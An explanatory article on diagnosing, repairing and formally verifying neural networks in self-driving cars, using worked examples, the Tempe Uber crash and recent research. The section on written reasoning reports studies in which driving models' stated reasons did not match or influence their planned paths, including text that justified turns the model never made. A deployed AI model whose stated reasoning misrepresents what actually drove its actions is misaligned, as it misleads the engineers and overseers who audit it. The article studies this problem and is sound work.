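# Verifying learned components in autonomous vehicles: explaining failures and guaranteeing their absence

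## What it means to explain, repair or rule out a failure

A self-driving car runs software that turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, throttle and braking. Much of that software now consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Most are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Learned components can handle traffic that nobody has managed to capture in rules, but they sometimes make dangerous mistakes. Engineers can often find the cause of such a mistake and correct it, but this does not establish that the car is now safe in all similar situations. Being certain of that requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case in a stated set.

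### Where the learned components sit

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the older design for driving software, a pipeline of modules. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules may contain a neural network, and perception usually does.

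An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a driving command or a planned path. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, one network replaced everything between the cameras and the actuators. The label is now used more broadly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current end-to-end models still compute intermediate descriptions of the scene, such as a map of which space is occupied. They count as end-to-end because their developers train the parts together towards the final plan.

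Waymo's robotaxis fall between the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a vision-language model that interprets rare scenes, and a decoder that uses the output of both to predict the behavior of other road users and generate trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those trajectories. Such a layer is a run-time monitor, which checks commands during driving and can reject or replace unsafe ones.

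The choice of design affects how easily engineers can trace a mistake. If a car with a pipeline fails to brake for a cyclist, they can check the list of objects that the perception module produced. If the cyclist is missing, the fault lies in perception. If the cyclist is listed, they check the later modules. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering produces no such list. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, said that the company had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", a remark quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla gave them up because codifying human values by hand proved too difficult. Waymo warns in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures". Waymo competes with the firms that build such networks,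 so its warning alone would carry limited weight, but Elluswamy conceded much the same point even though Tesla is one of those firms.

In Waymo's warning, "black box" means a model whose decisions people find hard to understand. The phrase also has a narrower use, for a type of access to a model. Someone with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while someone with white-box access also sees its weights and architecture. A company's engineers therefore have white-box access to a network that may still be a black box in Waymo's sense.

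A tester's access to a model limits what they can learn about it. With black-box access, a tester can run the model on chosen scenes, alter one detail at a time and count the failures. A single failure refutes the claim that the model never fails, but these tests cannot prove the claim, because an untested input may always lie between two tested ones, and inputs and outputs alone put no limit on what the model does there. With white-box access, an engineer can also follow the signals inside the network, change its weights, and calculate what it does over a whole set of inputs at once.

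### Three claims about a failure

Let $f$ be the network, $x_0$ the input on which it failed, and $P(x, y)$ the statement that output $y$ is acceptable for input $x$. The failure is then $\neg P(x_0, f(x_0))$, where $\neg$ means "not".

An explanation is a claim about why this input failed. It names some condition $C$, say low sun in the camera image. In a common form it sets the failed input beside a version $x_1$ that differs only in lacking that condition:

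$$C(x_0) \;\wedge\; \neg P(x_0, f(x_0)) \;\wedge\; \neg C(x_1) \;\wedge\; P(x_1, f(x_1))$$

With the low sun the network fails, and without it the same scene gives an acceptable output. (The condition can also be something inside the network, such as the value of one weight, and then the comparison is with an altered network.)

A repair replaces $f$ with a changed network $g$. The claim is that this input no longer fails:

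$$P(x_0, g(x_0))$$

A guarantee is the claim that no input in a stated set $S$ fails, with $\forall$ for "for every":

$$\forall x \in S:\; P(x, g(x))$$

The explanation concerns two inputs to the old network, and the repair concerns one input to the new network. The guarantee concerns every input in $S$, which is usually infinite, so it does not follow logically from results for a few inputs.

More ambitious explanations have the same limitation. Suppose engineers show that $f$ fails whenever the sun is low. That covers many inputs, but $f$ may also fail at noon. For a guarantee, they would also have to show that every failure of $f$ in $S$ involves low sun, that $g$ is right on every low-sun input, and that the change from $f$ to $g$ broke nothing elsewhere. Each of these is a claim about all inputs of some kind, so the engineers would still have to prove it, although the explanation helps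 them see where to look.

Conversely, a guarantee over a set that contains $x_0$ does imply the repair of $x_0$, but the proof need not explain why the old network failed.

### A braking network and a patch that fails

A network small enough to work through by hand makes the gap concrete. Let $x$ be the distance to the car ahead divided by 100 m, so that $x = 0.4$ means 40 m. The network returns a braking command $b$, where 1 is full braking and 0 is none:

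$$b(x) = 1 - 2\max(0,\; x - 0.1)$$

The term $\max(0, x - 0.1)$ is a single artificial neuron of the most common type, a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It outputs zero until the gap exceeds 10 m and then rises in a straight line. The network multiplies that output by −2 and adds 1, so it brakes fully up to 10 m and more gently as the gap grows beyond that. The requirement is a command of at least 0.5 for every gap from 0 to 40 m.

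At 40 m the neuron outputs 0.3 and the command is $1 - 0.6 = 0.40$, which is a failure. The explanation is that the weight of −2 takes away too much braking at that distance. With a weight of −1.5, the command would have been 0.55.

Suppose that an engineer leaves the weight alone and adds a second neuron to lift the command near the failed input:

$$b'(x) = 1 - 2\max(0,\; x - 0.1) + 3\max(0,\; x - 0.36)$$

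At 40 m the new term adds $3 \times 0.04 = 0.12$, which raises the command to 0.52, so the repair claim is true. The guarantee is false because the original command is already below 0.5 at 35 m, and the new neuron adds nothing until 36 m.

| Gap | Original command | Patched command | Patched command meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| 35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
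| 36 m | 0.48 | 0.48 | no |
| 37 m | 0.46 | 0.49 | no |
| 38 m | 0.44 | 0.50 | yes |
| 40 m | 0.40 | 0.52 | yes |

The patched network still fails at every gap strictly between 35 m and 38 m. A tester who checks it every 5 m from 0 to 40 m gets nine passes and misses all of these failures. Closer spacing would catch this range of failures but could miss a narrower one. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) identifies covering infinitely many inputs with finitely many simulations as the critical difficulty for methods that reason from simulation. Some of these methods address this by bounding how much the output can change between tested points. The same question of whether passing tests rule out a failure arose on public roads with Waymo's recall over stopped school buses.

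The other possible fix, changing the weight from −2 to −1.5, satisfies the requirement everywhere. Its command never rises as the gap grows, so its lowest value between 0 and 40 m is 0.55, at 40 m. Both fixes correct the input that failed and pass a test at 40 m. We can tell them apart because we know that this fix's command never rises, which is a small proof derived from the network's formula and covering the whole range.

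Such an argument is easy to find for a network with one or two neurons. For networks in general, Tran and Xiang note that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case.

### What a proof needs, and what it covers

The requirement on the braking network is a specification, a precise statement of which inputs or situations are covered and what must hold in all of them. A counterexample is an input or situation inside the specification where the required property fails, such as the 36 m gap for the patched network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) explains that many specifications have two parts: the properties assumed to hold, and the properties the system guarantees when they do. If the assumptions don't hold, nothing is guaranteed.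 For example, at 60 m, beyond the range of the specification, the original network commands no braking and the patched one commands 0.72. Braking this hard for a vehicle 60 m away risks a collision from behind, and a proof about gaps up to 40 m would not reveal the problem.

A proof method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. The test every 5 m would be unsound if nine passes counted as a proof, because it would approve the patched network. A method that answered "don't know" to everything would be sound but useless. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

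Practical methods often give up completeness for speed. One family, which Tran and Xiang survey, calculates the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the specified inputs and checks whether it overlaps the set of unsafe outputs. If the calculated set is exact, an overlap means that some input fails. Exact sets can take too much computation, so many tools calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the true one. If this larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe outputs, the property holds. An overlap may come from a real failure or only from the slack in the estimate. For the braking network with a weight of −1.5, a tool that estimated the lowest command 0.1 too low would report 0.45 and could not confirm the property, even though it is true.

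Proving that a network meets its specification also does not prove that the car will behave safely. Tran and Xiang separate work on the learned component alone from work on the closed loop, in which each of the controller's commands affects the vehicle and so changes the controller's next input. For the closed loop, the property to prove is a condition on the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, rather than on the network's output. Methods for the closed loop often compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in at a given time, starting from a stated set of states. The braking network, for example, can satisfy its specification at every moment while the car still crashes. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop, so if it first detects a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead, it will hit that vehicle even under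 full braking.

Vehicle makers and regulators describe a system's limits by its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises draft UN rules that emphasise defining the ODD. An ODD might read "motorways, daylight, no snow". A specification for a proof, however, has to say which numbers may enter the network, and for a camera network those are pixel values. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images a camera could record on a motorway in daylight. The required behaviour can be just as hard to specify, and Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define.

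### Two meanings of "verification"

In engineering standards, verification is any check that a requirement is met. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, takes its definition from an international standard: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Both test reports and proofs can be objective evidence. The August 2024 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the industry's guidance on AI in safety-related functions, accordingly includes component testing, virtual testing and physical testing in its clause on verification and validation. The narrow meaning also appears in standards. A glossary from Squoring, a software vendor, lists the objective-evidence definition alongside "formal proof of program correctness", which it attributes to another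 international standard.

Company documents also use the language of proof for evidence from testing. Waymo writes of safety that is "proven, not just promised", and says that it tests improvements in its simulator while an automated evaluator, the Critic, verifies the fixes. This is verification in the wide sense, based on evidence from a very large number of simulated cases. Waymo does not claim in that account to have a mathematical proof covering every case in a set.

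Regulators also ask for the wide kind of evidence. The UN vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Manufacturers must demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026).

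Formal methods researchers and safety engineers use the word "verified" differently, so readers who know only one of these literatures can easily misread the other. If a carmaker says it has verified its pedestrian detector because the detector met a threshold in a test campaign, a reader trained in formal methods may wrongly assume that a proof exists. A research paper may call a controller "verified" after proving one property of one network over a narrow range of inputs, which a safety engineer could mistake for evidence that the vehicle meets its safety requirements.

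## Finding out why a driving model failed

Engineers reconstruct the event from the vehicle's logs, which record what the sensors measured and what the software did. They then replay the recorded data through the software to see whether the mistake recurs. In simulation, they change one factor at a time, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, until the mistake disappears. They compare the runs to find the component that went wrong, and if it is a neural network, they look inside it. Engineers can learn a lot before that last step, as the investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 shows.

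### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and described what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

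The investigators built a timeline from a playback of the sensor and vehicle data that Uber gave them. The software had reported no sensor or system failure. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | other | stationary |
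| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
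| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane. The software's possible goals also didn't include crossing the road away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might still have predicted her crossing from her measured velocity, but only if it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout. The fault therefore lay in both perception, which produced unstable labels, and prediction, which depended on stable ones.

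The planner added a further problem. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced because of false alarms. Removing the delay would not have been enough to stop the car in time. At 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, and the software limited its braking to 7 m/s². The stopping distance at that rate is

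$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27\ \text{m}$$

Slowing down could still have given the woman time to get clear. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulation covered 20 variations of her walking speed and crossing angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car let her walk past the point where the paths crossed. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic.

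Uber also re-simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman correctly from 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the crash. Since the crash, Uber had changed how the software predicted pedestrians' paths, kept tracking history and handled emergencies. Because the re-simulation tested these changes together, it doesn't show which were needed to prevent the crash. To find out, engineers would have to rerun the scene with each change on its own.

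The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and leaves out the classification errors. She had looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The NTSB lists as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that seldom fails. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cites the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

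The NTSB expects a system under development to make mistakes, so it asks whether the company had planned for them. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Better software would have removed one cause of failure, while a second operator or an active emergency brake might have caught failures that nobody had yet diagnosed.

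The investigators could find the technical faults because Uber's software recorded a class and a predicted path for each object. They could not tell from these logs why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Answering such questions requires tools that examine the network itself.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient can miss an important input when the output has reached its maximum. The braking network from the previous section brakes fully at any gap below 10 m, so at 5 m its gradient is zero, even though it brakes only because the gap is short.

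Integrated gradients fixes this by comparing the input with a baseline that stands for the absence of information, often a black image. For a model output $S$, an input $x$ and a baseline $z$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - z_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(z + t\,(x - z)\big)\, dt$$

To calculate it, an engineer blends the baseline into the real image in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel and its baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real image and the baseline. In the braking network, with an input gap of 5 m and a baseline gap of 40 m, the average gradient is about −1.71 and the difference in $x$ is −0.35, so the attribution is +0.6. This equals the rise in the braking command from 0.4 to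 1.

The result depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, $x_i - z_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian in black clothing at night would receive almost no attribution, even if the network relied heavily on those pixels.

Computing gradients requires white-box access. It also produces a plausible picture for nearly any network, so it is hard to judge by eye whether a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests for attribution maps, which are also called saliency maps. The first resets the network's weights to random values, layer by layer from the output end, and compares the new maps with the original. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the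 correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the whole of Inception v3, a large image classifier. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Plain gradients passed both tests. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative signs in the map lost their correlation with the original almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so an engineer looking only at the picture could have mistaken it for an explanation.

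*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects, which is closer to what a car's perception module does. Failing such a test is a good reason to distrust a map for that task, but passing is weaker evidence that the map is right, since a map can react to the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

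### Counterfactual inputs and causal confusion

A more direct way to find out whether a pedestrian affected the output is to remove the pedestrian from the image and run the model again. This needs only black-box access, but it is hard to change nothing else. The model may react to the pedestrian's shadow if it is still in the image, or to a smudge left by the edit.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take in camera images, generate text about the scene and output a path for the car. For each scene, they identified the object cited in the model's text as the reason for its manoeuvre, outlined it in every frame, and erased it with an image-editing network. They chose the network by having five people rate the output of three candidates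 for realism and for leftover shadows and reflections; the winner scored 4.61 out of 5. They also discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights.

Erasing an object is an intervention, and interventions can reveal mistakes that don't show up in recorded data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains why with an example. Suppose a network learns to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each recorded image, and the image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something else applies the brakes.

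They produced the same problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the network could see. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings and played worse. They also pointed to results that Wang and colleagues had obtained for driving in a realistic video game:

| Network's input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
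|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network that did better on recordings had nearly twice as many collisions, though the spread between runs was wide (5.72 for the 6.49 figure). In recordings the light and the braking always occur together, so neither a held-out test nor a plain replay of the log can separate their effects. To separate them, an engineer has to switch the light on and off while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

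De Haan and colleagues' remedy also uses interventions. They trained one network to act on any of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ input factors, with each subset standing for a hypothesis about what caused the expert's actions. They then chose among the subsets by letting the network act in the environment, or by asking the expert what to do where the hypotheses disagreed most. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticizes these demonstrations for using simplified environments with the misleading factor added by hand, and concentrates instead on networks that copy the driver's previous action. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where human drivers look to steer training towards relevant parts of the image, still describes causal confusion as common.

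### Probes of internal representations

If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer may want to know whether the network registered the pedestrian at all. A probe is a small classifier that tries to answer this from the network's internal values. Let $h(x)$ be the list of values that one layer produces for the image $x$. The engineer records $h(x)$ for many scenes with and without pedestrians and fits

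$$\hat{p}(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + c)$$

where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the estimated probability that a pedestrian is present, $w$ and $c$ are numbers set by training the probe, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This requires white-box access. If the probe works on new scenes but gives a low value for the failed one, the network probably lost the pedestrian at or before that layer. A high value suggests that the fault came later.

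A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something that tends to accompany pedestrians, such as crosswalk stripes. To test whether the network uses the information, the engineer changes $h(x)$ just enough to flip the probe's output and checks whether the planned path changes.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) applies this distinction to driving VLAs. Earlier studies had found that some planners hardly react to badly corrupted images but react strongly to a change in the car's reported speed. The paper points out two possible explanations, which call for different repairs: the visual evidence may be missing from the model's internal representation, or it may be there without affecting the planned path.

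### Written reasoning

Vision-language-action (VLA) models write out a reason before they produce a path, and reading it requires no special access to the model. The reason explains a failure only if the path depended on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of VLA models, warns that this text can be coherent yet have no causal link to the driving decision.

The easiest check is whether a model's reasoning text agrees with its planned path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. It used a classifier to extract the steering and acceleration actions from each text, then compared them with the actions in the planned path. Every stated action matched in only 3 to 50 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. This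 measure is strict, because one mismatch among four actions counts as a failure. Averaged over individual actions, agreement was between 50 and 77 percent.

Manalu and colleagues used a simpler measure, whether the path ended on the side that the text named. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes, while the path from NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The endpoint is a coarse measure, since a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend may still end up to the right. But the median endpoints of Alpamayo's "left" and "right" paths were also only 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA.

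Agreement between the text and the path does not show that the text influenced the path, because the model's input can include a navigation instruction, such as "turn left", that could produce both. To test for influence, Manalu and colleagues edited the text before the model computed its path. In different versions, they reversed the decision, negated it, swapped it for one from another scene, or replaced the whole text with meaningless filler. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, so that sensitivity to wording would not count, and expressed the remainder as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras. This kind of test requires inserting text partway through the model's run, so black-box access is not enough.

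The results reversed the ranking. For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path by 3.26 percent of the camera effect on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by 15.65 percent. For these models, having some text mattered more than what the text meant. Alpamayo-1.5, whose paths often disagreed with its text, was more sensitive to meaning, with effects between 14 and 19 percent. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path but has little influence on it, so an engineer who checked only for agreement would wrongly trust AutoVLA's text over Alpamayo-1.5's.

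Other interventions also showed that the reasoning text had little influence on the planned path. When Wagner and colleagues removed the reasoning from four models, planning scores barely changed, and for three of the four they rose slightly. One of the four, OneVL, generates its text in a separate part of the network, and its path does not depend on that text at all. When Wagner and colleagues made the text of two Alpamayo models nonsensical, the paths stayed mostly reasonable.

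When text and path disagreed, the actions in the text were usually better. For eight of the ten models, carrying out the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion gave better plans than the models' own paths. Wagner and colleagues conclude from this that written reasoning is more trustworthy for auditing than people assume. That conclusion seems too strong for diagnosing a failure. A good plan that the car did not follow helps locate the fault in the step from text to path, but it does not explain the path the car took.

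*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested what the planned path does depend on by training versions of the same models with different information withheld, using about 50,000 samples from recordings of real driving. With all the information included, the main model had a closed-loop score of 92.38. With neither camera images nor written reasoning, it scored 92.54. With both of these but without the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal, it scored 79.19. The model had learned to extend the car's current motion, which it could do without camera images. Part of the reason is that the test covers three seconds, and a car's current motion predicts much of what it will do in that time.

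Song and colleagues then mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history but left the images unchanged, and the planned turn changed direction. In every case they inspected for one of the models, the text still gave correct reasons for turning in the original direction. An investigator who read that text after a crash would have found a convincing explanation for a decision the model never made.

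A model's written reasoning can still change correctly with the scene. After Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the images, the new text consistently stopped mentioning it, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre the text described. Written reasoning is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. If the text gives a parked van as the cause, an engineer can remove the van and see what the car does.

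### What a correct explanation is good for

A correct explanation helps engineers choose a repair. More training images of similar pedestrians may help if a probe and a follow-up intervention show that the network never represented the pedestrian, but they may do little if it did and the planner did not use the information. In the Tempe case, the diagnosis pointed to the rule that erased an object's history when its classification changed, and Uber changed the software to keep that history.

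Explaining a failure can also suggest a specification. The Tempe timeline concerns one woman on one road, but the rule behind it is general, so engineers can write an equally general requirement to exclude it: a change of label alone must not reset a moving object's predicted speed to zero. This requirement covers cars, cyclists and animals, as well as sequences of labels that no log contains. Engineers can check it on chosen cases, have a program search for violations, or try to prove that it always holds.

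The explanation is based only on the runs that were compared, so it cannot settle whether the requirement holds. In Volvo's 20 variations, for example, the pedestrian always walked in a straight line at constant speed. A pedestrian who stopped halfway or turned back might expose a different fault. One failure can also have several causes, and correcting the prediction rule would have left the one-second braking delay in place. An explanation that a verifier computes is stronger because it comes with a proof over a stated set of inputs.

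## Repairing the failure and testing the repair

Once engineers know why a driving model failed, they can retrain it with more examples of the situation, fine-tune it on those examples alone, add a hand-written rule that overrides it, or keep the car out of the conditions in which it fails. Any of these repairs can break something that used to work. Engineers look for such damage with regression tests. They run the old and new software on the same set of scenes and list every scene that only the old software handled correctly. With $f$ for the old network, $g$ for the new one and $P$ for an acceptable output, as before, the regressions in a test set $T$ are

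$$\{x \in T : P(x, f(x)) \wedge \neg P(x, g(x))\}$$

If this list is empty, no scene in $T$ got worse, but scenes outside $T$ may have.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

To retrain a network, engineers search the fleet's recordings for scenes like the one that failed, label them correctly, add them to the original training data and train again. This process doesn't keep the network's other behaviour fixed, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) warn in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that it can change a network arbitrarily and introduce new faults. Retraining can take weeks, and it requires the original data, which the company may no longer have. A network trained on thousands of extra school buses might also start to classify yellow lorries as school buses, so the regression tests should include yellow lorries.

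Fine-tuning continues training from the current weights, using only a small set of new examples. It takes less computation than full retraining, but the network can forget what it learned from the original data. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured this on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes five numbers describing the situation around an aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. They fine-tuned a network known to violate a safety property, then tested it on 5,466 inputs that it had previously got wrong and 5,466 that it had got right. The fine-tuned network got 216 of the first group and 650 of the second group wrong. Accuracy over both groups rose from 50 to 92 percent, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the new errors.

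A more cautious form of fine-tuning changes only one layer, penalises large changes and stops early. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on an image classifier, using 752 photographs, most of which it had misclassified. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not fall, but its accuracy on the 752 stayed near 19 percent.

### Rules and restrictions

A rule such as "stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out" doesn't change the network's weights, and anyone can read it. It still relies on perception to detect the stop arm, and it can conflict with other behaviour, as Uber's one-second braking delay did in the Tempe crash. Regression tests for a new rule should therefore include scenes where it conflicts with an old one, such as an ambulance coming up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus.

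Restricting the ODD is meant to keep the car out of the situation altogether, without changing the driving software. Waymo did this after an empty car met a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected the water and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

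A restriction works only if somebody recognises the excluded conditions in time. In May, Atlanta flooded before the authorities had issued a flash-flood advisory, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck and that one drove into a flooded road at normal speed with a passenger aboard. In November, the company paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Ordinary regression tests are little help in checking such a repair, because the driving software has not changed. Engineers can instead use past weather records to check whether the restriction would have taken effect before the roads flooded,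 and count the trips it would have cancelled.

Lifting a restriction requires evidence that the underlying fault is gone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes a restriction that it lifted too early. Six times in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The first repair had dealt with closed ramps, but these cars came in from the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began to resume it on 25 June, with software that recognised construction zones better and gave them higher priority over other hazards.

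### Repair by linear programming

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights step by step and may never correct every listed input. Provable repair calculates a change that is certain to correct them, and it finds the smallest such change to one layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the method with a network of three neurons. For inputs between 0 and 2, only two of them matter:

$$N(x) = -\max(0,\; x) + \max(0,\; x - 1)$$

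The network outputs −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. Suppose the first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0.

Repair is difficult because each weight affects both how steeply a neuron's output rises and where the neuron switches on. For example, doubling the weight on $x$ in the second neuron turns it into $\max(0, 2x - 1)$, which rises twice as steeply and switches on at 0.5 instead of 1. Because neurons switch on and off as the weights vary, the network's output doesn't change in proportion to the weights, and searching directly for the best change is NP-hard.

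Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on. The second copy has adjustable weights and calculates the output, using the on/off pattern from the first. For any fixed input, the output then changes linearly with the weights of any one layer. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the weight on $x$ in the first and second neurons, and let $c$ be the change to the constant in the second:

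$$N'(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5a$$

$$N'(1.5) = -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c$$

The requirement becomes a pair of linear constraints:

$$-1 \le -0.5 - 0.5a \le -0.8$$

$$-0.2 \le -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c \le 0$$

Finding the smallest changes that satisfy such constraints is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves efficiently. Here the answer is $a = 0.6$, $b \approx 1.13$ and $c = 0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. If the constraints have no solution, the solver proves that no change to that layer of the two-copy network will work.

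The guarantee covers only the two listed inputs. The repaired network outputs about −1.6 just below $x = 1$ and about −0.47 just above it. The original network output −1 at that point, with no jump. The jump appears because the first copy still switches the second neuron on at $x = 1$, where the new weights already give that neuron an output of 1.13. In a steering command, a jump like this could be worse than the original error. The patched braking network also failed close to its repaired input.

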